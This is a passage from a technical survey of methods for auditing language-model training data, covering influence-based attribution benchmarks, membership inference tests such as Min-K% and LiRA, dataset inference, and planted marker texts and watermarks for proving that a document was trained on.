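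BM25's poor result on facts partly reflects the design of the test. Subtracting its score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" leaves little except the word "France". BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. The influence methods, however, needed the incorrect sentence for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore", so in practice an auditor would have to write one.

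Each result also rests on a single random seed.

### Invented facts and diluted evidence

Researchers can be more certain where a model learned a fact if they invented the fact themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in CATT, a benchmark introduced in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. They then asked the model about each fact in a format that no document teaching it had used.

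Recall was the share of the N documents teaching a fact that appeared among a method's N highest-ranked documents. As N rose from 1 to 50 on the functions task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. All the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because each function name and rule used distinctive words.

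Some decline is reasonable, since none of 50 equivalent documents has much influence on its own. But Yu and colleagues found another cause, which they call dilution. Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and standard methods average over all the tokens in the document.

The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p / (1 − p))

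The loss on the right is the negative log-odds. The factor (1 − p) is 0.01 for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, and 0.80 for a token with probability 0.20. A crucial word therefore counts for less when the model has learned it better. Critics of influence functions had pointed out this problem with thoroughly learned text, and here it occurs at the level of single tokens.

Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one experiment with gradient similarity, recall was 0.01 without either change. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the average gain from both changes ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity.

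They also tested the changes on an older benchmark of real facts by removing the documents that each method ranked highest, retraining, and measuring how much accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% for TRAK with the new loss, compared with 8% before. For EK-FAC, it fell by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% before. This is good evidence that the new loss finds documents that matter. But keeping only the top tokens made little difference here, and an auditor without known answers has no obvious way to decide how many to keep.

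### Why the verdicts differ

BM25 does well when the documents that teach a fact share rare words with the question. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overlap by changing names in the training documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned something false. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's top 50 results then included 31% of the supporting documents, compared with 63% for gradient similarity. In earlier tests without this change, BM25 had often scored higher.

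Topic similarity can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models with seven billion weights on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then looked for the training example with the most influence on a harmful answer. When half of the examples were harmful, the influence methods picked a harmful one at least 92% of the time for Llama 2. When 8% were harmful, the methods picked a harmful one at most 7% of the time. RepSim, which compares the model's activations at the last token of each text, picked a harmful one 98% of the time.

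The failure is real, because the harmful examples clearly caused the behaviour. The fine-tuned model complied with about 90% of harmful requests with those examples in its training data and 0.5% without them. RepSim's success is less impressive than it looks. Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it separated unsafe examples from the rest. RepSim scored 0.99, but its score fell to 0.59 when the harmless data included polite refusals of harmful requests, because refusals resemble the answers they replace. WildGuard, a safety classifier that uses only the text, not the model under study, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. RepSim also did badly on CATT, where topic was little help.

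Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The most convincing is that if the model has curvature in only a few directions, the damping constant dominates and the formula reduces to gradient similarity. That fits their finding that methods with and without curvature often scored alike. They also argue that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far. This argument is weaker, because influence functions account for the direction of a change as well as its size. They also did not test EK-FAC, the strongest of the standard methods in CATT.

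Some errors come from a mismatch with the training procedure. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through the training run. Their standard was a narrower kind of retraining that leaves one example out of a single step, then repeats the rest of the run in the same order. This removes most of the random variation.

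The existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. When Deng and colleagues corrected the formula for AdamW, the rank correlation between its estimates and retraining results rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one learning rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, the corrected formula reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried and 0.28 at the highest. Accuracy also fell as the number of training steps after the example grew. A method that works for a short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate may therefore fail for pretraining.

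Different methods may not measure the same thing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with up to eight billion weights. The methods came from families based on gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family.

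Low agreement does not show which method is right, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit it by choosing whichever method supports their claim. A company that commissions an influence analysis should choose the method before anyone sees the results.

The standard an influence estimate must meet also depends on its purpose. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* proves that treating the network as linear introduces substantial error into TRAK's scores, but that the method can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. That may be enough for an engineer looking for bad data, but not for a court dividing compensation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose what to train on.

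### Models too large to retrain

The largest training run in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues used about a thousandth as much text as Olmo 3's pretraining. Jiao and colleagues note that even the linear datamodeling score takes hundreds of retrainings, and consider it infeasible beyond fairly small language models. An auditor of a commercial model has to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that training data has consistent effects on models of different sizes. If so, a developer could retrain a small model many times and apply the results to a large one. This seems safer for broad categories of data than for single documents, since Grosse and colleagues found that different kinds of text ranked highest in small and large models. Direct evidence on larger models is discouraging. In models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents that supported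 a fact reached EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases, according to work by Ruis and colleagues that Sindlinger and colleagues cite.

Failures in small tests probably carry over to larger datasets better than successes do. Web data contain more repetition and more near misses than CATT does, so a method that fails to find 50 documents among a few thousand is unlikely to do better among billions.

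A test that takes less compute than retraining is to train the finished model slightly further on the documents a method ranks highest and measure how much more likely the disputed output becomes. Researchers call the result a tail-patch score. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked the score against full retraining and describes it as a meaningful substitute. The score measures the effect of adding text, so it may understate the importance of a document the model has already memorized.

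Developers can often retrain the last stages of a model, since a single round of fine-tuning takes far less time than pretraining. If a company suspects a batch of fine-tuning data, the model's supplier can start from the checkpoint before that round, leave out the whole batch, and repeat the run with several random seeds. This would test the batch's influence directly, but only for that stage.

Reinforcement learning needs more care because the model generates some of its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing an example can change what the model encounters later. Replaying the old logs without the example would miss that change, so the supplier would have to let the model generate its answers again during retraining.

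A supplier that wants to use influence estimates for pretraining data could first run a test like CATT, by fine-tuning a copy of its own model on invented facts and checking whether the estimation method finds the documents the model learned them from. Failing would be a good reason not to use the method, though passing would not show that it works on pretraining data.

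## Membership inference: testing whether a document was in the training data

A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its articles usually cannot search the training data or retrain the model, but it can measure how well the model predicts the articles. Training lowers the loss on the text it uses, so a model should predict text from its training data slightly better than similar text it was not trained on. Membership inference tries to detect that difference. Researchers call the tests "attacks" because early work studied whether models leak private data. Most of the tests need the probability of each token, which anyone can compute for an open model but many commercial interfaces do not return.

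### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest test computes a document's average loss per token and flags the document as training data if the result falls below a threshold. This produces many false positives because some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. Several later tests are designed to correct for this. One divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, since predictable text also compresses well. Others subtract a second model's loss on the same text, or compare the text's loss with that of slightly altered copies.

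Min-K% ignores the easy words. It takes the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages the loss on those alone:

score = −(1/m) × the sum of ln p(token) over the m least likely tokens

Min-K% is based on the assumption that an unseen document usually contains a few words that the model gives very low probabilities, while a document from the training data contains fewer such words. Suppose two passages of ten tokens both have an average loss of 0.88. In the first, eight tokens have a loss of 0.1 and two have a loss of 4. In the second, eight have a loss of 0.6 and two have a loss of 2. A threshold on average loss cannot separate the passages. With k set to 20, Min-K% averages the loss of only the two least probable tokens in each passage. The first passage scores 4 and the second scores 2, so the second is classed as more likely to be training text.

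Both tests apply one threshold to every document. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, works out what loss to expect for the particular document x. The tester trains many reference models with the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so that about half of them train on x. The tester then records each reference model's loss on x, fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on x and another to the rest, and compares the height of the two curves at the target model's loss ℓ:

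Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

Suppose the average loss on x is 2.0 for reference models that trained on it and 2.1 for those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. If the target's loss is 1.95, it lies 0.5 standard deviations below the first average and 1.5 below the second. The ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125), or about 2.7, so the observed loss is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on x as if it did not.

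LiRA in effect repeats counterfactual retraining until the tester knows the normal range of losses, so it takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked a model with 140 million weights and got an AUC of 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 64. Increasing the number from 128 to 256 barely improved the AUC. The tester also needs the developer's training recipe and data much like the developer's own, so a newspaper could not use the method.

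### Test sets that gave away the answer

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported that tests requiring much less computation worked well on large language models, with AUCs of up to about 0.8. To evaluate these tests, they needed documents that a model had certainly not trained on, so they used documents written after its training data ended. WikiMIA, the most popular of these test sets, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as the training text and pages about events from 2023 onwards as the unseen text.

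The two groups of pages differ in much more than whether the model trained on them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate them without using a language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, a rule that looked for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the older pages, and a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which queried the model, had identified 43.2%.

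Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack in this way on all eight test sets they examined, including one built to avoid the problem. That set compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the vocabulary changed even in one month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a label from the template for a conference with a March deadline. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently found severe differences in all six collections they checked. They also counted at least ten new attacks in 2024, and most recent studies had relied on collections of this kind.

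An attack evaluated on a flawed test set might still detect training and ignore the dates. To check this, Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, replaced the older WikiMIA pages with Wikipedia text from the same era that the developers of the Pythia models had held back from training. Neither group now contained training text, so a sound test would have had an AUC of about 0.5. Min-K% still separated the groups with an AUC of about 0.7 and labelled the older text as training data.

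### What fairer comparisons find

A fair comparison needs used and unused documents that differ only by chance. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used the Pile, a public dataset whose creators had set some documents aside before the Pythia models trained on the rest. They ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for most kinds of text but was around 0.7 for computer code.

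Duan and colleagues give two reasons. The models made roughly one pass over a huge dataset, so each document had little effect on the weights. The held-out documents also closely resembled the training data. On average, more than 30% of the short word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia and arXiv documents appeared in the training data. When the researchers discarded held-out documents with a lot of overlap, the attacks scored much higher. On medical papers, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.512 to 0.792. They warn against using this filter because it selects held-out documents that are unlike the training data, so an attack can succeed by recognising unfamiliar text.

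*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) avoids the filter by using the order of training. Developers normally shuffle their data first, so the text a model processes just before a given checkpoint should resemble the text just after it. For the Pythia checkpoints at step 97,000, the benchmark compares 1,000 passages from earlier steps with 1,000 from the next 1,500 steps. Classifiers given only the text had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected if the split is fair.

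The six published attacks did no better. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, and none was significantly above 0.5. On a 7-billion-weight model from the OLMo family, the best of five attacks reached 0.521, still within the range of chance. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a true AUC of 0.52, so there could still be a faint signal. The results also average over all kinds of text, and Wang and colleagues accept that some kinds, such as code, may be easier to detect.

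*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 32 billion weights and to the later stages of training. It matched documents used in training with unused ones on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, then ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models. The zlib test, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, tied for the best average AUC (0.68) with the best attack that learns from labelled examples.

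The attacks did much better than average on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The five best attacks that need no labelled examples had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 there on OLMo 3. Mathematical content does not explain this, since the effective attacks averaged only 0.61 on a maths forum and 0.57 on mathematical web pages. Repetition does not explain it either, because ordinary web pages appeared more often in the data and were harder to detect. The result is encouraging for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier trained on benchmark questions, although it comes from very few collections.

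The overall figure of 0.68 is probably too high. Shi and colleagues discarded unused documents if at least 20% of their runs of 13 consecutive items (13-grams) occurred in the training data. The same kind of step raised scores for Duan and colleagues. A word-counting classifier could not tell the remaining groups apart, which rules out obvious differences in vocabulary. But the classifier did not see the rest of the training data, so it could not detect that unusually few documents there resemble the unused ones. The language model may well predict the unused documents worse for that reason.

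Mismatched documents can also make a working test look bad. When Shi and colleagues deliberately left the two groups of documents unmatched, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the loss threshold's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib test's by 0.31. An auditor therefore cannot correct for a poor comparison by subtracting a fixed amount from the AUC.

### LiRA on language models

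The weak results could mean that the attacks are poor or that there is little to detect. To investigate, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on language models at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 of them for each attack in their main experiments. They trained each target model in a single pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget.

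| Weights in the target model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Models therefore reveal some evidence of membership, and attacks that use little compute miss much of it. But even an attacker with the developer's recipe and a pool containing the real training data had an AUC below 0.7 under these conditions. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. It is unclear how far this bound applies to commercial models, since those are far larger and the AUC did not change steadily with size.

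Individual verdicts were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to have been in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 287 had not been, even though half of the whole pool had. For a typical training document, the probability of a correct verdict had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across random seeds and target models. A developer could thus train two models on identical data and find that the attack detects a document in only one of them.

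### Repeated text and fine-tuning

Text repeated in training is easier to detect because each pass further lowers the model's loss on it. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights in two ways, using the same total number of tokens. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Text from late in training was also easier to detect, since fewer later steps had altered its effect.

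Fine-tuning often combines these conditions, since the dataset is small, the developer may train on it several times, and this training comes last. Duan and colleagues point out that earlier studies finding membership inference effective had mostly looked at fine-tuned language models and classifiers. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred customer records therefore has more reason to worry about exposure than the author of one web page in a pretraining dataset.

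Using data late in training is not enough on its own to make it detectable. In the OLMo 2 models, the effective attacks averaged about 0.6 on conversations from supervised fine-tuning and 0.50, no better than guessing, on the answer pairs from preference tuning.

### Newer attacks, inside and outside the model

Loss reduces the model's internal computation to a single number, so some researchers look for stronger signals inside the model. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses signals from the attention layers, and *G-Drift MIA* (2026) uses the drift that a gradient causes in the model's internal features. Such attacks require access to the model's internals.

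Richer signals make a fair comparison more important. A model's activations reflect the topic and style of a text, so a classifier that uses them could separate articles from 2016 and 2023 just as a word counter does. Attacks that learn from labelled examples already show a related weakness. When Shi and colleagues trained the best of these attacks in the OLMo 2 experiments on different kinds of text from the kind they tested, its AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.61.

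CheckMIABench includes one direct test of whether access to the weights helps. It evaluates MoPe, a 2023 attack that adds random noise to the weights and measures how much the loss on a document changes. At a false positive rate of 1%, MoPe detected 2.5% of the passages used in training on the smallest Pythia model, but only 0.6% on the largest, less than the 1% expected from guessing. Its AUC was never significantly above 0.5. Any attack based on attention or feature drift would have to pass the same kind of test before an auditor could rely on it.

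With commercial models, an outsider may see only the generated text. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, introduce SimMIA, an attack that needs only this text. It gives the model the first part of a document, requests the next word many times, and scores how close the answers are in meaning to the real word. It repeats this for every word, then checks how the scores change when passages not used in training precede the document. On existing benchmarks, its AUC was on average 15.7 points higher (on a scale of 100) than that of earlier text-only attacks.

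Those benchmarks were WikiMIA and a version of the Pile comparison that filters out overlapping documents, so both have the flaws described above. For current commercial models, Yi and Li built a new test set that compares Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 with events from 2025, a wider gap than in WikiMIA. A high score on this test could mean that the model was trained on the older pages, or only that its training data included a lot about 2016 and nothing about late 2025.

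### What a flag is worth

Even at a false positive rate of 1%, most of the documents that a test flags as training data can be false positives. Suppose a developer used 1,000 of a publisher's 10,000 documents and the test detects 5% of those. It flags 50 documents correctly and 90 wrongly, so only 36% of its flags are right. If the false positive rate is 3%, there are 270 false flags and the share falls to 16%. If the developer instead used 9,000 of the documents and the false positive rate is 1%, the test produces 450 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 98% are right. The publisher therefore cannot interpret a flag without knowing both the false positive rate and roughly how much of its archive the developer used.

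A negative result is even less informative. In the first case, 950 of the 9,860 unflagged documents were in the training data, so the chance that an unflagged document was used is 9.6%, compared with 10% before the test. Neither a developer nor a privacy regulator could treat the result as evidence that the document wasn't used.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that for a commercial model nobody outside can establish the false positive rate at all. They consider what it would take to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained on document x. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag x if the developer had left it out:

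false positive rate = the probability, over training runs without x, that the test flags x

This probability concerns one document, x, across the many models that could have been trained without it, but the accuser has only one model and many documents. Suppose that half of all the models a developer could have trained without x would predict x perfectly, and that none would do so for any other unused document. Testing the other documents would suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for x is 50%. To measure the rate for x, the accuser would have to retrain the model repeatedly without x, which requires the developer's data, its methods and a great deal of money.

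Researchers have tried to use other documents in place of the missing models, most commonly documents published after training ended. WikiMIA showed the problem with this approach, which is that newer documents differ from older ones in ways unrelated to membership. Comparing only documents from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces these differences, but it works only for sources that publish steadily, and only if the cutoff is accurate. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data postdates the official cutoff. The developer may also have collected a particular site a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the site's recent articles are in the data and there is no membership for the test to detect.

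Another approach compares a published text with versions that its author never released. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne as Harry Potter. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data, but the model still predicts the published text better than a copy with the name Leo Osborne, because it has trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books. The same error occurred with real data in the experiment on syndicated news, where training on other versions of a story led a test to flag the exact article almost every time.

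There is good reason to demand a false positive rate for the specific document being tested, even though investigators in other fields accept error rates from similar cases. When researchers relied on similar cases for these tests, the resulting scores mostly measured when the text was written. An auditor with the training order and checkpoints could make a much better estimate, as Wang and colleagues did, but could also search the training data directly and would not need the test.

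Membership inference is still useful despite this argument. A developer that controls training can train a model with and without certain records to check a privacy protection. Researchers who extract training text from models also use membership tests to choose which outputs to examine first, where a false alarm only wastes some time.

### Dataset inference: pooling many passages

Maini and colleagues propose testing a whole collection, such as an author's books, rather than a single passage. The author supplies passages that the developer may have used and comparable passages that nobody outside has seen, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's losses then:

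1. runs 52 membership tests on every passage;
2. uses half of the passages to fit a formula that gives more weight to the tests that best separate the two groups;
3. applies the formula to the other half and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of so large a difference if the two groups were really alike.

Pooling passages helps because random variation averages out. Suppose passages used in training score on average only 0.1 standard deviations better than unused ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53. With 100 passages in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 standard deviations, too large to detect the effect reliably. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error falls to 0.045, less than half the effect.

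The method worked well on the Pile, even though the individual tests it combines do little better than guessing. For a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, it distinguished training text from held-out text in all 20 of the dataset's collections, with p-values below 0.001 in all but one. When both groups came from held-out text, it raised no false alarms in any of the 20 collections at a p-value threshold of 0.1. However, a true false positive rate of up to about 14% would be compatible with seeing no false alarms in 20 trials.

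The larger difficulty is that pooling passages makes any average difference between the groups easier to detect, whatever its cause. If final chapters are slightly more polished than drafts, and therefore 0.1 standard deviations easier to predict, 1,000 passages will make that difference statistically significant too. A tiny p-value suggests that the difference is not due to chance, but it doesn't show whether training or editing caused it. Maini and colleagues therefore require that the two groups come from the same distribution and that the comparison passages have stayed private. The Pile meets these conditions because its creators split the documents themselves, but most authors have never set aside a random share of their work.

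*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) suggests generating the missing comparison text with a language model trained to imitate the author, and correcting for the difference between generated and natural writing. This could help authors who have no drafts, but the test would depend on the accuracy of the correction. The method also does not solve the Harry Potter problem, because nobody has reviewed or quoted the generated passages.

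Dataset inference therefore only partly answers Zhang and colleagues. It overcomes the weak signal that was the main obstacle in the Pile experiments, but it does not supply the missing models trained without the disputed text. Its p-value would be valid if an author chose at random which of several equivalent passages to publish, and if publication left no trace elsewhere on the web. Ordinary writing rarely meets the second condition. Zhang and colleagues consider random marker text, watermarks and long verbatim extracts to be sounder evidence, because a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

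## Planted marker texts and extracted passages

Ordinary membership tests can't prove that a model was trained on a document, because nobody outside the developer can tell how the model would have responded to the document if it hadn't been trained on it. A publisher can avoid this problem by adding something random to its documents before releasing them. Mapmakers have long done something similar, inventing streets so that they can recognise copies of their maps.

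### One string out of a thousand

Suppose the *Courier* generates 1,000 random strings. It picks one at random, hides it in the code of its web pages, where only a crawler is likely to read it, and keeps the other 999 secret. When the developer releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the developer didn't train the model on the pages, the published string is as likely as any other to have the lowest loss, a chance of one in 1,000.

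Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. The owner picks a string at random from a set X and accuses the developer if the string is among the k with the lowest loss. Then

false positive rate ≤ k / (number of strings in X)

The proof is that in any model, at most k strings can hold the k lowest places, so a random draw picks one of them with probability at most k divided by the number of strings. Some strings may be much easier for the model than others, but this doesn't affect the bound because the draw didn't depend on it. The newspaper therefore doesn't need to know how a model trained without its pages would behave.

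An auditor can also use a marker text to distinguish between versions of a story. The 39 other sites that ran the news agency story do not carry the *Courier*'s string, so training only on their pages should not make a model assign it a higher probability than similar strings.

Two conditions protect the developer from a false accusation. First, the newspaper must choose the string at random and should be able to prove that it chose before training began, for example by depositing the list with a notary. Second, the string must have no effect on the rest of the web, which rules out the name of a famous character but allows hidden gibberish.

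For the test to detect anything, the string also has to survive the developer's filters and removal of duplicates, the model has to see it often enough to learn it, and the newspaper needs access to the model's probabilities.

### How often a marker must appear

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, measured how far the published string stands out from the unpublished ones:

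Z = (loss on the published string − average loss on the others) / standard deviation of the others

If the unpublished strings have an average loss of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the published one has a loss of 4.6, then Z is −4. Putting the string in more documents lowers its loss, although in small models, marking more than about 200 documents brought little further gain. Making the string longer reduces the standard deviation, because the loss is an average over tokens. Four times as many tokens would roughly halve the standard deviation, and the same gap would then give a Z of about −8.

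Wei and colleagues tested a large model, BLOOM (176 billion weights), using strings already in its training data. The strings were hashes, which are random-looking codes that software computes from files, in posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The test detected hashes reliably (a Z below −2) once they occurred about 90 times. Some of the longest, at 128 characters, reached a Z below −10 after only 12 occurrences, while the shortest, at 32 characters, needed more than 100 for a strong result. Two long hashes with many occurrences gave weak results because the repeats were all in the same document and so appeared in fewer training steps.

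Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, got much weaker results from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on three trillion tokens. They used another language model to write the trap passages, which they inserted at random points in public-domain books. The table gives the AUC of their best test.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
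|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC was about 0.8 when the text was very unusual and about 0.65 when it was predictable.

Several differences probably explain the gap between the two studies. BLOOM has about 135 times as many weights and trained on about a ninth as much text, and hashes are less predictable than generated prose. In their own experiments, Wei and colleagues found that markers became harder to detect as the training data grew, but detection stayed strong if the model grew too. A publisher can't work out in advance how many copies of a marker it needs, because it doesn't know which models will train on its pages.

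A thousand copies of a planted passage would ruin a novel, but a website can hide them across many pages. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a widely used web crawler collects text from an invisible page element. Most developers remove duplicates by comparing whole documents, which leaves the planted passages in place, but a developer that also removed repeated passages would delete them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore replaces exact copies with slightly different versions of the same planted passage.

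Paraphrasing would destroy a random string used as a marker. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses markers that also steer the topic of a text, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. However, other writers can pick up a meaningful marker, and the guarantee against false accusations holds only if none do.

Another kind of watermark can be detected without access to the model's probabilities. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the text's owner rewrites it to use slightly more green ones. A model trained on the text may then also use more green words. If half of all words are green, 1,000 words of ordinary output should contain about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. If each word were independent of the others, at least 560 would appear by chance about once in 13,000 such samples.

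*Leave No TRACE* (2025) detected such watermarks from outputs alone, and the signal was already pronounced when about half of the training data was watermarked. The signal was weaker for tasks with short or predictable answers, which leave the model little choice of words. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a proven limit on the false positive rate. Both papers tested fine-tuning, where marked text makes up a far larger share of the data than one publisher's pages would in pretraining.

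### The order of benchmark questions

The order of a benchmark's questions can serve as a random marker, even though nobody planted it. If the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, the published order is one random draw from an enormous number of possible orders. A model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than the others.

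Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this idea. The simple version compares the probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value is the number of random orders that score higher, plus one, divided by m + 1. With 100 random orders, it cannot fall below about 0.01, however strong the evidence. Their improved version splits the file into about 50 blocks, shuffles the questions within each, and tests whether the published order scores higher than the average shuffled order consistently across blocks. This allows much smaller p-values.

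Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The three sets that appeared once went undetected, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Every set that appeared ten times or more had a p-value below one in ten billion. In further runs, sets became detectable at about four copies.

The test found little evidence of contamination in five public models. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. Oren and colleagues considered this result borderline because they had run dozens of tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several in the chat versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

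Such findings are valid only if the questions were in random order. Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 files of the benchmark MMLU because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them. The method also misses training on questions that the developer shuffled or that were reworded.

### The order of training

When developers shuffle their training data, the random order can serve as a marker of that training run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this order to test whether one model descends from another in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Models memorize recent training text slightly better than earlier text, so a model that comes from a particular run should tend to assign higher probabilities to passages that appeared later in it. If the model is independent of that run, the random shuffle guarantees that any correlation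 between probability and position is due to chance.

The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples make them detectable. For a correlation r over n passages, Z is roughly r√n, so a correlation of 0.01 gives a Z of 2 with 40,000 passages and 6 with 360,000. Subtracting an independent model's loss on each passage removes much of the noise and reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

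Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, using 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and five million for OLMo. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six models. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. In one OLMo model, the order of its first pass through the data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

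The test also exposed an error in the documentation for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The documentation lists the training data as a version of the Pile dataset without duplicates, but the model's probabilities correlated with the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers had often used this model to study how training works.

An auditor could use this test to check a developer's claim about which training run produced a model. The developer would have to commit to the data order before training, since it could otherwise sort passages by the finished model's loss and present the result as the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test does not show whether a particular document was in the data.

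| Random element | Who chooses it | Model | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap of 100 tokens | Publisher | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000, for an AUC of 0.75 |
| Random string | Publisher (hashes stood in for it) | 176 billion weights | About 90 |
| Order of questions | Benchmark's creators | 1.4 billion weights | About 4 copies of the benchmark |
| Order of training | Developer | 1 to 12 billion weights | One pass, pooled over many passages |

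### What counts as memorised

Most authors have not planted marker texts in their work, so they have to look for their own words in the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) defines a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct it from the model by any means. Extraction is the narrower case in which the model's output reproduces the text.

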